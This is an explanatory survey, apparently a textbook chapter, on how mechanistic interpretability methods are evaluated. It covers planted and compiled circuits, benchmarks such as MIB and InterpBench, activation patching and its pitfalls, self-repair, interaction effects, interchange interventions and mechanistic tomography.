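The method returned 80 edges, 40 of which belong to the circuit. This is far better than guessing, since 80 edges picked at random would include about four correct ones. But the other 40 edges don't belong to the circuit, and the method missed ten that do.

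The 40 false edges mostly waste time, because the researcher has to test each one and may describe a role for a component that has none. The ten missing edges are a harder problem, because the result doesn't show which of the 920 rejected edges they are. If they carry out a step of the computation, the researcher's account will describe the wrong algorithm. If they form a second route to the same output, disabling the 80 edges may not stop the behaviour. Low precision is therefore tolerable in a shortlist for further tests, but a claim to have found the whole mechanism needs high recall.

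### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a positive control on the methods of neuroscience, their own field, by applying them to a simulation of the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. The simulation reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out by moving numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. The researchers used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated only their start-up.

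They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain lesions. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors form parts of simple devices such as adders, which aren't specific to any game, but a careless researcher could conclude from the results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

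The recordings were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on like a nerve impulse. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though the ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.

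Two of the analyses did detect real features of the chip. One was Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results of arithmetic. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The other analysis compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

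The methods identified parts that mattered and signals that varied together, but they did not show how the chip executes an instruction. An explanation would describe how transistors form logic gates, how gates form adders and registers, and how these carry out the instruction cycle. More data would not have helped, because the researchers already had the complete state of the chip.

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains than on a microprocessor, though they acknowledge that the two differ. Brains are analogue, massively parallel and the product of evolution, and a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Studying the responses of single units may also make more sense in a brain, if its areas are more specialised.

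A stronger objection is that the chosen behaviour, starting a game, uses many of the chip's functions at once. The researchers concede that they might have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single operation. Research on circuits in language models is closer to that case, because it uses narrow tasks and pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. The researchers also judged the results against what an engineering student would learn about the chip, without counting hits and misses. The study is good evidence that these methods don't explain a system when applied naively, but it doesn't show how much partial information they provide.

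### Building a network around a known answer

Researchers can count a method's correct and incorrect findings if they build the network themselves. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a program into weights that make a transformer carry it out. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Because the weights are calculated from the program without training, the mechanism is known exactly.

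The resulting networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they contain no superposition (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). A method could therefore do well on them just by looking for nonzero weights.

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to carry out known programs. Their training procedure relies on activation patching, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with addition. A program that adds 17 and 25 carries a 1 and gets 42. If a researcher replaces that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, the program outputs 32. To train a network to carry out this program, the researcher assigns the carry to a particular component, replaces that component's activation on 17 + 25 with its activation on 30 + 47, and trains the network to output 32.

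This still allows components without an assigned role to influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped the activations of those components too and penalised any change in the output. Components outside the planted circuit often affected the output without the penalty, but had little effect with it.

Even so, the planted circuits are a reliable reference mainly for the kind of intervention used in training. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros (zero ablation), some components outside those circuits affected the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that zero ablation has a reputation for being unreliable.

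Small networks that learn an algorithm through ordinary training avoid some of this artificiality. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network represents the numbers as angles on several circles and scores each possible answer $c$ roughly as

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

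where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, each $k$ is one of a few frequencies, and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. For the correct answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. For wrong answers, at least some of the cosines are smaller. A researcher can therefore test whether a new method finds these circles.

No one built this mechanism into the network, so the known answer is itself a result of interpretability research, though an unusually well-tested one. It also describes one particular trained network. Zhong and colleagues later found that similar networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task, so anyone who trains a new network has to check which algorithm it learned.

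For autoencoders, artificial data with known directions play the same role, and for audits of whole models, researchers have planted hidden objectives.

### How the benchmark scores are computed

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It uses one network with a planted indirect-object circuit and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

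For the planted network, the score is the AUROC over edges. This is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5.

The ordinary models have no answer key, so the benchmark measures how closely circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Its faithfulness score $f$ is the ratio $Q_{\text{circuit}}/Q_{\text{full}}$ from Wu and colleagues' formula for unfaithfulness, with $Q$ measured as the rise in the logit difference above that of a network with every activation replaced. If that network gives −3.3, the full network 3.5 and a circuit 2.8, faithfulness is 6.1/6.8, or 0.90. The benchmark measures it for circuits that keep different shares $k$ of the edges, from 0.1 per cent upwards, and combines the results into the circuit-model distance:

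$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Zero is a perfect score. A second measure, CPR, is the area under $f$ itself. Circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does get a higher CPR, so it can exceed 1.

The table combines results from Mueller and colleagues with those from a competition on the same benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The first column is AUROC (higher is better), and the others are CMD (lower is better).

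| Method | Planted circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Harder science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | – | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
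| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Filtering unstable edges | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The last method is a competition entry that discards edges whose scores change sign between bootstrap samples and also changes how it selects the remaining edges. Another entry averaged the scores of several methods and achieved the best CPR for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task (2.43). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner, because the ranking depends on the measure. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that its attribution method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

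Exact edge patching has an excellent CMD on GPT-2 small but, oddly, ranks the planted edges worse than random scores do. Mueller and colleagues suggest that, because the method is slow, they may have used too few examples, or that testing edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many at once. The result may also be a fluke, since it comes from only one planted network.

A CMD near zero is weak evidence about circuits small enough for a person to read, because large circuits account for most of the integral. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they contained 1 per cent of the edges, and reproduced it perfectly from then on, the method's CMD would be about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent is roughly 325 edges, so every circuit small enough to read could fail without raising the CMD much above zero.

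AUROC can also make a method look better than it is. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on planted circuits to predict which edges belong to the circuits in other models. Its median AUROC on 16 new cases was 0.946. But when they allowed it to return no more edges than the planted circuit contained, its median precision was only 0.534 and its median recall 0.462. EAP and ACDC, which prunes edges by patching them, had higher precision and recall despite slightly lower AUROCs.

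This happens because planted circuits contain so few of a network's edges, a median of 5.7 per cent in these cases. In the 1,000-edge network above, a method might rank 25 of the 50 circuit edges in its top 50 and spread the rest through the next 100. Half of its top 50 would be wrong, but its AUROC would be about 0.96, because 850 of the 950 other edges would rank below every circuit edge.

MIB also tests whether methods can locate a single variable, such as the carry in addition. The researcher makes swaps like the one with 17 + 25 and counts how often the model gives the answer that the program predicts. In Llama's best layer, a method that trains directions for this purpose succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Selected neurons reached 58 per cent and selected autoencoder features 55 per cent. But nobody knows whether Llama uses a carry, and if it adds in some other way, even a perfect method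 would score below 100 per cent. Arad and colleagues report higher scores on some other variables from nonlinear methods, but warn that such flexible methods might locate variables that the model doesn't contain.

### Scoring automated researchers against published circuits

Because planted networks are small, some researchers use published analyses of real models as answer keys. *MechRL* (2026), for example, describes an AI agent that searches for circuits and earns rewards for good ones. If the agent recovers the published components, the paper counts this as evidence that it has found the real mechanism, because people identified those components without using the agent's reward. The paper also checks that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour and that random circuits of the same size don't reproduce it. These checks are useful because human researchers may have made mistakes that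 an agent would repeat.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examined this kind of scoring. The researchers gave the components of six published circuits to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent proposed hypotheses, tested them with experiments such as activation patching, and revised them, using an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched those in the original papers.

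The agent's descriptions often matched the published ones, though rarely perfectly. Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the score doesn't measure what they added.

The agent may also have already known some of the answers. Like GPT-5, Claude could describe the indirect-object circuit without any data, and it listed individual heads and their roles. It also guessed an algorithm much like the published one for a circuit that tracks the contents of boxes. Claude never mentioned recognising the indirect-object task while analysing it, so a researcher reading its reports could easily have missed the problem.

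To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed shuffled results into the evidence for the indirect-object task:

$$\text{evidence} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. If the answers came only from memory, accuracy should have stayed the same even at $\alpha = 1$, where none of the real evidence is left. Claude was therefore using the evidence, at least in part.

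The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on "Mary". At $\alpha = 0.7$, "Mary" keeps about 27 per cent, and shuffling might move another 63 per cent to a random word. On a single prompt, the random word looks more important. But over ten prompts the random word changes and the correct name still gets about 27 per cent, so a careful reader could recover the pattern. Claude may have done this, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. Newly planted circuits would be a cleaner test, because no model could have read about them.

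Agents can also lose marks for correct answers. One published analysis of Pythia-160M describes head 2.6 as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may still fit the original task, but it is too unreliable to justify marking a different description wrong.

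The researchers also tested the published groupings of heads by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's output changed. Heads with the same role should be nearly interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more distinct groups, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings therefore capture some real differences between heads, but the boundaries between groups are far from clear.

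Whole circuits vary in quality too. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations outside published circuits with activations from other prompts and checked whether the circuits still gave the full model's answers. The indirect-object circuit did so 99 per cent of the time, but a circuit for completing Python documentation did so only 34 per cent of the time. Three of the four automatic methods they tested found circuits of the same size as the published ones that did slightly better on average. Scoring those methods by their overlap with the published circuits would penalise them for edges that may be improvements.

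### Whether scores carry over to learned mechanisms

Planted circuits avoid these doubts about the correct answer, but they may be cleaner than anything a network learns on its own. Each InterpBench network performs one task, so its components don't have to serve other purposes, and it has too few features to show superposition. Gupta and colleagues argue that the benchmark is still a useful minimum standard, because a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large language models.

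EAP's record is a reason to doubt even that. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on 16 planted networks, EAP did poorly, while ACDC and EAP-IG did best. But EAP depends on gradients, and training the networks until they passed every swap test had made their gradients very small. EAP is among the better methods on the ordinary models in MIB, so its poor results on the planted networks were probably due to how Gupta and colleagues made them.

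Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their networks are. They ran ACDC on compiled, planted and ordinarily trained networks for 11 tasks, then measured accuracy after ablating the components it rejected. The planted networks behaved more like the ordinary ones than the compiled networks did. However, the ordinary networks were also small, and each was trained on a single task.

Geng and colleagues compare planted and learned mechanisms more directly. They ran four circuit-finding methods on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in pretrained language models. They then took pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method and checked whether the circuit that better matched the model's answers on new prompts also had the higher score on a standard faithfulness measure. Overall, the worse circuit scored higher in 8.7 per cent of pairs in the planted networks and 18.0 per cent in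 the pretrained models. For circuits from EAP-IG, the figures were 2.5 and 24.4 per cent. For Edge-SP, a method that learns which edges to keep, the rate was slightly higher in the planted networks, at 16.2 per cent compared with 13.2 per cent in the pretrained models.

Many of these mistakes were small. When the score chose the worse of two EAP-IG circuits in a pretrained model, that circuit matched the model's answers only 1.1 percentage points less often on average than the better one. The two sets of tasks also differ in many ways besides whether somebody planted the mechanism, so the comparison can't show that planting caused the gap.

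The circuits themselves show a larger drop. On every planted task, EAP-IG's circuits matched an average of at least 99.7 per cent of the model's answers. On the pretrained models, they averaged 98 per cent for indirect objects but 83 per cent for acronyms and 34.5 per cent for Python documentation. EAP-IG's near-perfect results on planted networks therefore gave no warning of its poor result on the documentation task. The best method also varied by task. Edge-SP did better than EAP-IG on documentation but averaged only 33 per cent on acronyms.

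## Perturbing the network and reading the effects

Most claims about what a component does rest on experiments that change the component and measure the effect on the output. Researchers can remove the component's contribution from a normal run to test whether the output depends on it. They can also restore its normal activation in a run where the behaviour is absent, which tests whether that is enough to bring the behaviour back. To learn what role the component plays, they need a more specific change, one that would affect the output differently depending on the role.

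Removing a component's information and restoring it can give different estimates of the component's importance. In the running example, the logit difference between Mary and John was 3.5 on the original prompt and fell to 2.3 when the attention head's output came from the changed prompt, a drop of 1.2. Now suppose the researcher runs the changed prompt, where the difference is −3.3, and restores the head's original output. If the difference rises only to −2.9, an increase of 0.4, the head looks a third as important as it did in the removal test.

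Heimersheim and Nanda use two arrangements to explain why removing a component and restoring it can give different results. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, removing one has no effect, while restoring one brings back the whole behaviour.

### Two pathways to the same output

In the toy network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, components A and B each copy the input, and either one is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both eliminates the behaviour.

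Circuit A, circuit B and the circuit containing both all reproduce the network's normal output. They differ only when the researcher sets A or B by hand and asks each circuit to predict the result:

| Intervention | Network's output | Circuit A predicts | Circuit B predicts | Circuit A with B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same as input | Same as input | Same as input | Same as input |
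| A set to off | Same as input | Off | Same as input | Same as input |
| B set to off | Same as input | Same as input | Off | Same as input |
| A set to on | On | On | Same as input | On |
| B set to on | On | Same as input | On | On |
| Both set to off | Off | Off | Off | Off |

Only the circuit with both parts is right every time. A researcher who preferred small circuits would not have found it, and could not have chosen between A and B either. Swapping their labels leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike must give them the same score. A researcher who has not intervened on each part separately should report that either pathway is enough, rather than publish one of the two diagrams.

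In this network, the interventions to add are obvious. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only on some inputs, and according to the position paper, finding interventions that expose it is an open problem. The mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe succeeded because the other hemisphere was an obvious candidate for the second pathway.

### Replacement values, changed prompts and metrics

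A researcher who removes an activation must replace it with another value. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists three common sources for that value: zero, an average over many inputs, and the activation from an input with a different answer. Only the last limits the change to the information that differs between the two inputs.

Setting activations to zero can put a network into a state it never normally reaches. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example from a compiled network that detects the letter A followed by B. The network stores the result in two complementary activations, one for true and one for false. With both set to zero, they represented neither answer, and the network's output fitted the correct values worse than a constant guess would have, with an R-squared of −0.51. The output does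 depend on the detector, but part of the poor fit comes from the impossible state.

The choice of changed input can matter as much. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, were the first to compare these choices systematically. Working in the restoring direction, they tried two ways of corrupting the prompt. One added strong random noise to the embeddings of the key words. The other swapped in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower" in a sentence about where the building is.

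An influential 2022 study by Meng and colleagues used noise and concluded that models recall facts mainly in their early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped words. It was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, word swaps gave the sharper peak.

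On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. Noise and word swaps detected different sets of heads. Noise also gave a negative score to head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10), which helps GPT-2 small detect repeated names. On normal prompts, this head attends from the second mention of the name to the first, but the noise largely destroyed that pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes activations outside their normal range and breaks the mechanism under study, though they call their evidence tentative.

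The output metric also affected which heads were found. With word swaps, logit difference detected both negative name movers, the heads that push against the right answer, while probability detected only one. If Mary's probability in the spoiled run is 1 per cent, restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most one percentage point, whereas restoring a helpful head could raise it by up to 99. Probability therefore tends to hide harmful components.

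Zhang and Nanda recommended word swaps and logit differences. Later work supports the concern about unnatural activations but shows that word swaps can miss relevant components. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads by the effect of removing each one. When the changed prompt contained three unrelated names, all four induction heads in the published circuit, which help to locate the repeated name, ranked in the top 26. When the changed prompt swapped the two names, none of the four did. This is probably because a swapped prompt still repeats a name, so much of the computation that detects the repetition is the same on both prompts.

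Researchers also choose how much of the network to change at once. Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects from restoring each layer separately. Restoring the layers jointly gave more pronounced peaks, so a plot made that way doesn't show what each layer would do alone.

### Strength and specificity

A large enough change to almost any part of a network will alter its output. An intervention therefore needs controls for the possibility that it simply caused damage. Four of them cover most cases:

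- **Random directions.** Changes of the same length in random directions show how much any disturbance of that size would do.
- **Matched components.** Activations usually vary little along a random direction, so beating one can be easy. A head from the same layer whose output is about as large, or a direction along which activations vary equally, is a stricter comparison.
- **Behaviours that should stay the same.** The researcher names these in advance, on the basis of the component's supposed role.
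- **Several strengths.** An effect that appears only under an unnaturally large change says little about normal operation.

In these invented results for the sentiment direction, the model completes "I would" after favourable reviews. A strength of 1 equals the usual gap between favourable and hostile reviews.

| Strength | Fall in logit difference | Average fall, random directions | Prediction error on unrelated text |
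|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

At strength 1, the effect exceeds the threshold of 1.2 from the earlier test plan, random directions have almost no effect, and the model still predicts unrelated text normally. At strength 4, the effect is larger, but random directions nearly match it and the model is clearly damaged, so the result is weaker evidence that the tested direction matters.

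An intervention can also succeed at its goal while disturbing something else. Erramilli trained a small transformer on sequences produced by two independent hidden processes, so that he knew the ideal estimate of each process's state exactly. He then steered the model's estimate of the first process using a signal that deliberately mixed in the second. The error on the first fell from 25.0 to 4.8, close to the 3.6 he achieved with a pure signal. But movement in the estimate of the second process, which should not have changed, roughly doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079.

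Very small changes have a drawback of their own when the aim is to measure a component's effect per unit of change. Erramilli bounds the error of such a measurement by

$$\frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\kappa^2 + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strength, $L$ limits how sharply the network's response curves, and $\kappa$ is the typical length of the change at strength 1. The other two terms are errors in the readings: $\tau$ is error that fails to cancel between the normal and altered runs, and $\nu$ is the remaining sampling error. If $L\kappa^2/2$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the first two terms add up to 0.52 at strength 1, 0.20 at strength 5 and 0.43 at strength 20. The $\tau$ term matters most when the output is something like a sampled answer or a rating. Logits repeat almost exactly, so a researcher who measures them can use much smaller changes.

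The effect of an intervention at one strength may not carry over to another. In one of Erramilli's small models, a gradient-based map of effects predicted the results of new interventions with an average R-squared of 0.94 at strength 5, but only 0.82 at strength 8, where the effects were smaller than the gradients predicted. Multiplying the whole map by a single correction factor, fitted on a few dozen test interventions, raised the R-squared at strength 8 to 0.96. It is therefore worth testing a few interventions of realistic size, even when gradients estimate every component's effect at once.

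### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and other researchers later showed that this kind of compensation is more general. In 2023, McGrath and others at DeepMind reported that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage spare capacity.

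In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads and found that self-repair is usually incomplete and that its size varies considerably between inputs. Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the logit difference with the drop in that difference after ablation. If a head directly contributes 1.0, but ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.4, the rest of the network has repaired 0.6.

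Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the network computes its scores. Self-repair can therefore occur without a dedicated backup component. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference and the other components contribute 3.0. If removing the head shortens the stream from 10 units to 9, normalisation enlarges everything that remains by about 11 per cent. The other components now contribute 3.33, which hides a third of the loss.

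Erramilli measured compensation between groups of heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with averages. On one prompt template, removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.46, and removing the eight backup heads lowered it by 0.35. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.87, compared with the 0.81 expected if the groups were independent.

The negative name movers hid even more of the name movers' contribution. Across eight kinds of prompt, removing the name movers caused an average loss of only 0.30 with the negative heads in place, but 2.13 once those heads were gone. The negative heads suppress a name that earlier heads have begun to copy. When nothing copies the name, they suppress it much less, which offsets much of the loss from removing the name movers. This interaction was larger than the one with the backup heads on every kind of prompt, whether the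 removed heads' outputs were replaced with zeros or with averages.

A small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component does little, because other components may compensate for its removal. To account for this, researchers can remove the component and its suspected substitutes together, or hold later components at their original values so that they can't respond. Holding them fixed isolates the component's direct contribution, but creates a combination of activations that might never occur naturally.

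### Interaction effects

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe self-repair and the gap between removing and restoring with a single formula. Let $Y(x)$ be the metric on the original prompt and $Y(x')$ the metric on the changed one. $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the metric on the original prompt when component $M$ takes its value from the changed prompt, and $Y(x', M(x))$ is the reverse. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))}_{\text{effect of removing}} = \underbrace{Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')}_{\text{effect of restoring}} + \text{INT}$$

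$$\text{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x')$$

The interaction, INT, measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For the head in the running example, it is 3.5 + 2.9 − 2.3 − 3.3 = 0.8, the difference between 1.2 and 0.4. In the network where either A or B is enough, suppose the input is on in the original run and off in the changed one. Removing A has an effect of 0 and restoring it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1.

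Interactions arise because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers respond nonlinearly to the combined result. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the response is linear over the range in question, and that otherwise its size is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component changed, how much everything that bypasses it changed, and how sharply curved the later layers' response is. When prompts are similar, the first two quantities are very small, so the interaction tends to be small too.

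One study ranked attention heads by the effect of removing them and by the effect of restoring them, to see how closely the two methods agree in practice. A correlation of 1 between the rankings would mean perfect agreement.

| Task in GPT-2 small | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
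| Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for the indirect-object task with unrelated names and 0.10 for Greater-Than. By contrast, every interaction was practically zero in 99 of 129 compiled networks from the InterpBench collection. A method can therefore do well on such networks without being tested on interactions, which are common in trained networks.

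The interactions explain some of the odd results on the indirect-object task. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, has an effect of 2.58, the largest of any head, but removing it has an effect of only 0.29 because its interaction is −2.28. Head 9.6, another name mover, ranks second of 144 heads by restoration effect and 142nd by removal effect. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoration effect, and between 15th and 128th by removal effect. Keeping only the heads with the largest removal effects would therefore miss some of the components that write the answer.

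Restoring fails in a different way. Nine heads in the published circuit help detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one does by restoring, in 19th place. The changed prompt contains no repeated name, so when the researcher restores just one of these heads, the later heads that would use its signal have little to act on.

Interactions also affect the evaluation of whole circuits. Removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 drop from removing only the 26 heads in the circuit. The drop from removing all the heads was the smaller of the two on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 once the circuit was gone, because those heads then pushed the output toward the wrong name.

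Measuring one head's total interaction with everything else takes only four runs per prompt pair. Finding out which other heads are responsible is much harder, because interactions can involve pairs, triples and larger groups. Separating all the interactions among the circuit's 26 heads would take a run for every subset of heads, or about 67 million runs per prompt pair. For all 144 heads, the number of runs has 44 digits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that exact correction is intractable for models of practical interest.

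They recommend reporting the interaction as a warning sign instead of trying to remove it. When the value is large, a ranking of single components may miss something, but the researcher can't tell from the value what that is. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had negative interactions, yet their effects barely changed when the researchers removed the main name movers. Another backup head, 10.2, had a small total interaction, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the same removal.

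### Interchange interventions

The swaps in the earlier example of carrying in addition are called interchange interventions. They test a claim about what a component does by checking whether the network's answer after a swap matches the answer a proposed program gives after the same swap.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that one component holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 2 + 3 + 4, but replaces the component's activation with the one from 5 + 1 + 2. If the researcher is right, this changes the partial sum from 5 to 6, and the network should output 10. The output should be 12 if the component holds only the first number, 8 if it holds the final total, and 9 if the network doesn't use it. An ordinary ablation would show only whether the output changed.

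Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the program's answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's answer after swap } i = \text{program's answer after swap } i\big]$$

If 170 of 200 swaps match, the accuracy is 0.85, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.80 to 0.90. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers usually report the accuracy without an interval, even though it comes from a sample of swaps and often from a partly random search. The accuracy also needs a baseline. If the program predicts no change for 60 of the 200 swaps, a component the network never uses would score 0.30, provided the network normally adds correctly.

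Interchange interventions distinguish the circuits in the two-pathway network because swapping in A's value from an input that is on has the same effect as turning A on. But each score applies to only one proposed program, and an incompatible program could score just as high, especially when the researcher allows very flexible mappings between program and network.

### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

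Many researchers swap an activation's value along a single direction instead of the whole activation, and they often train that direction to make the swap succeed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this can create an illusion. The trained direction may combine a part that tracks the variable but doesn't affect the output with a part that could affect the output but is normally inactive.

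Swapping in a value along a direction can make that direction seem to carry the input to the output when it normally doesn't, as a network with three hidden units shows. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. The network therefore outputs its input, and only unit 3 contributes to the result. A researcher tests the direction that points equally along units 1 and 2 by running the network on an input of 1 and swapping in the value along this direction from an input of 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the network normally used this direction to carry the input.

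Swapping unit 1 alone does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and swapping unit 2 alone does nothing because it is 0 on both inputs. Even swapping both units completely leaves the output at 1. The swap along the direction changed the output because it used the variation in unit 1 to change unit 2 from 0 to 2, a value it never takes in normal operation.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also satisfy it, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the apparent illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

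The reply weakens the case that such illusions are common, but the three-unit example still shows that they are possible. In that example, the direction gives complete control over the output but plays no part in how the network normally produces it. Researchers who want to claim that a direction carries a variable in normal operation should also check whether the effect survives when they remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers, and whether the swapped activations stay within their usual range. If the reply is right, failing the first check is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the effect is an illusion.

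### Many effects from few runs

Testing components one at a time takes many runs, and testing every pair takes far more. Erramilli proposes changing several components in each run and then working out the effect of each. He calls the approach mechanistic tomography, after the scanning methods that reconstruct an image from many partial views.

Suppose exactly one of eight components affects the output. A researcher can identify it in three runs, rather than using eight runs to change each component separately. The researcher changes components 5 to 8 in the first run, components 3, 4, 7 and 8 in the second, and components 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the third. If the output moves by 0.9, 0 and 0.9, the responsible component must be number 6, since it is the only one changed in the first and third runs but not the second.

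The general form is

$$\tilde{y} = Ax + w$$

where $\tilde{y}$ lists the measured changes, each row of $A$ records which components a run changed and by how much, $x$ contains the unknown effects, and $w$ is whatever the sum of separate effects fails to predict. With fewer runs than components, many values of $x$ fit the measurements. The method gets round this by assuming that only a few effects are large, and searching for a short list of components that explains the results.

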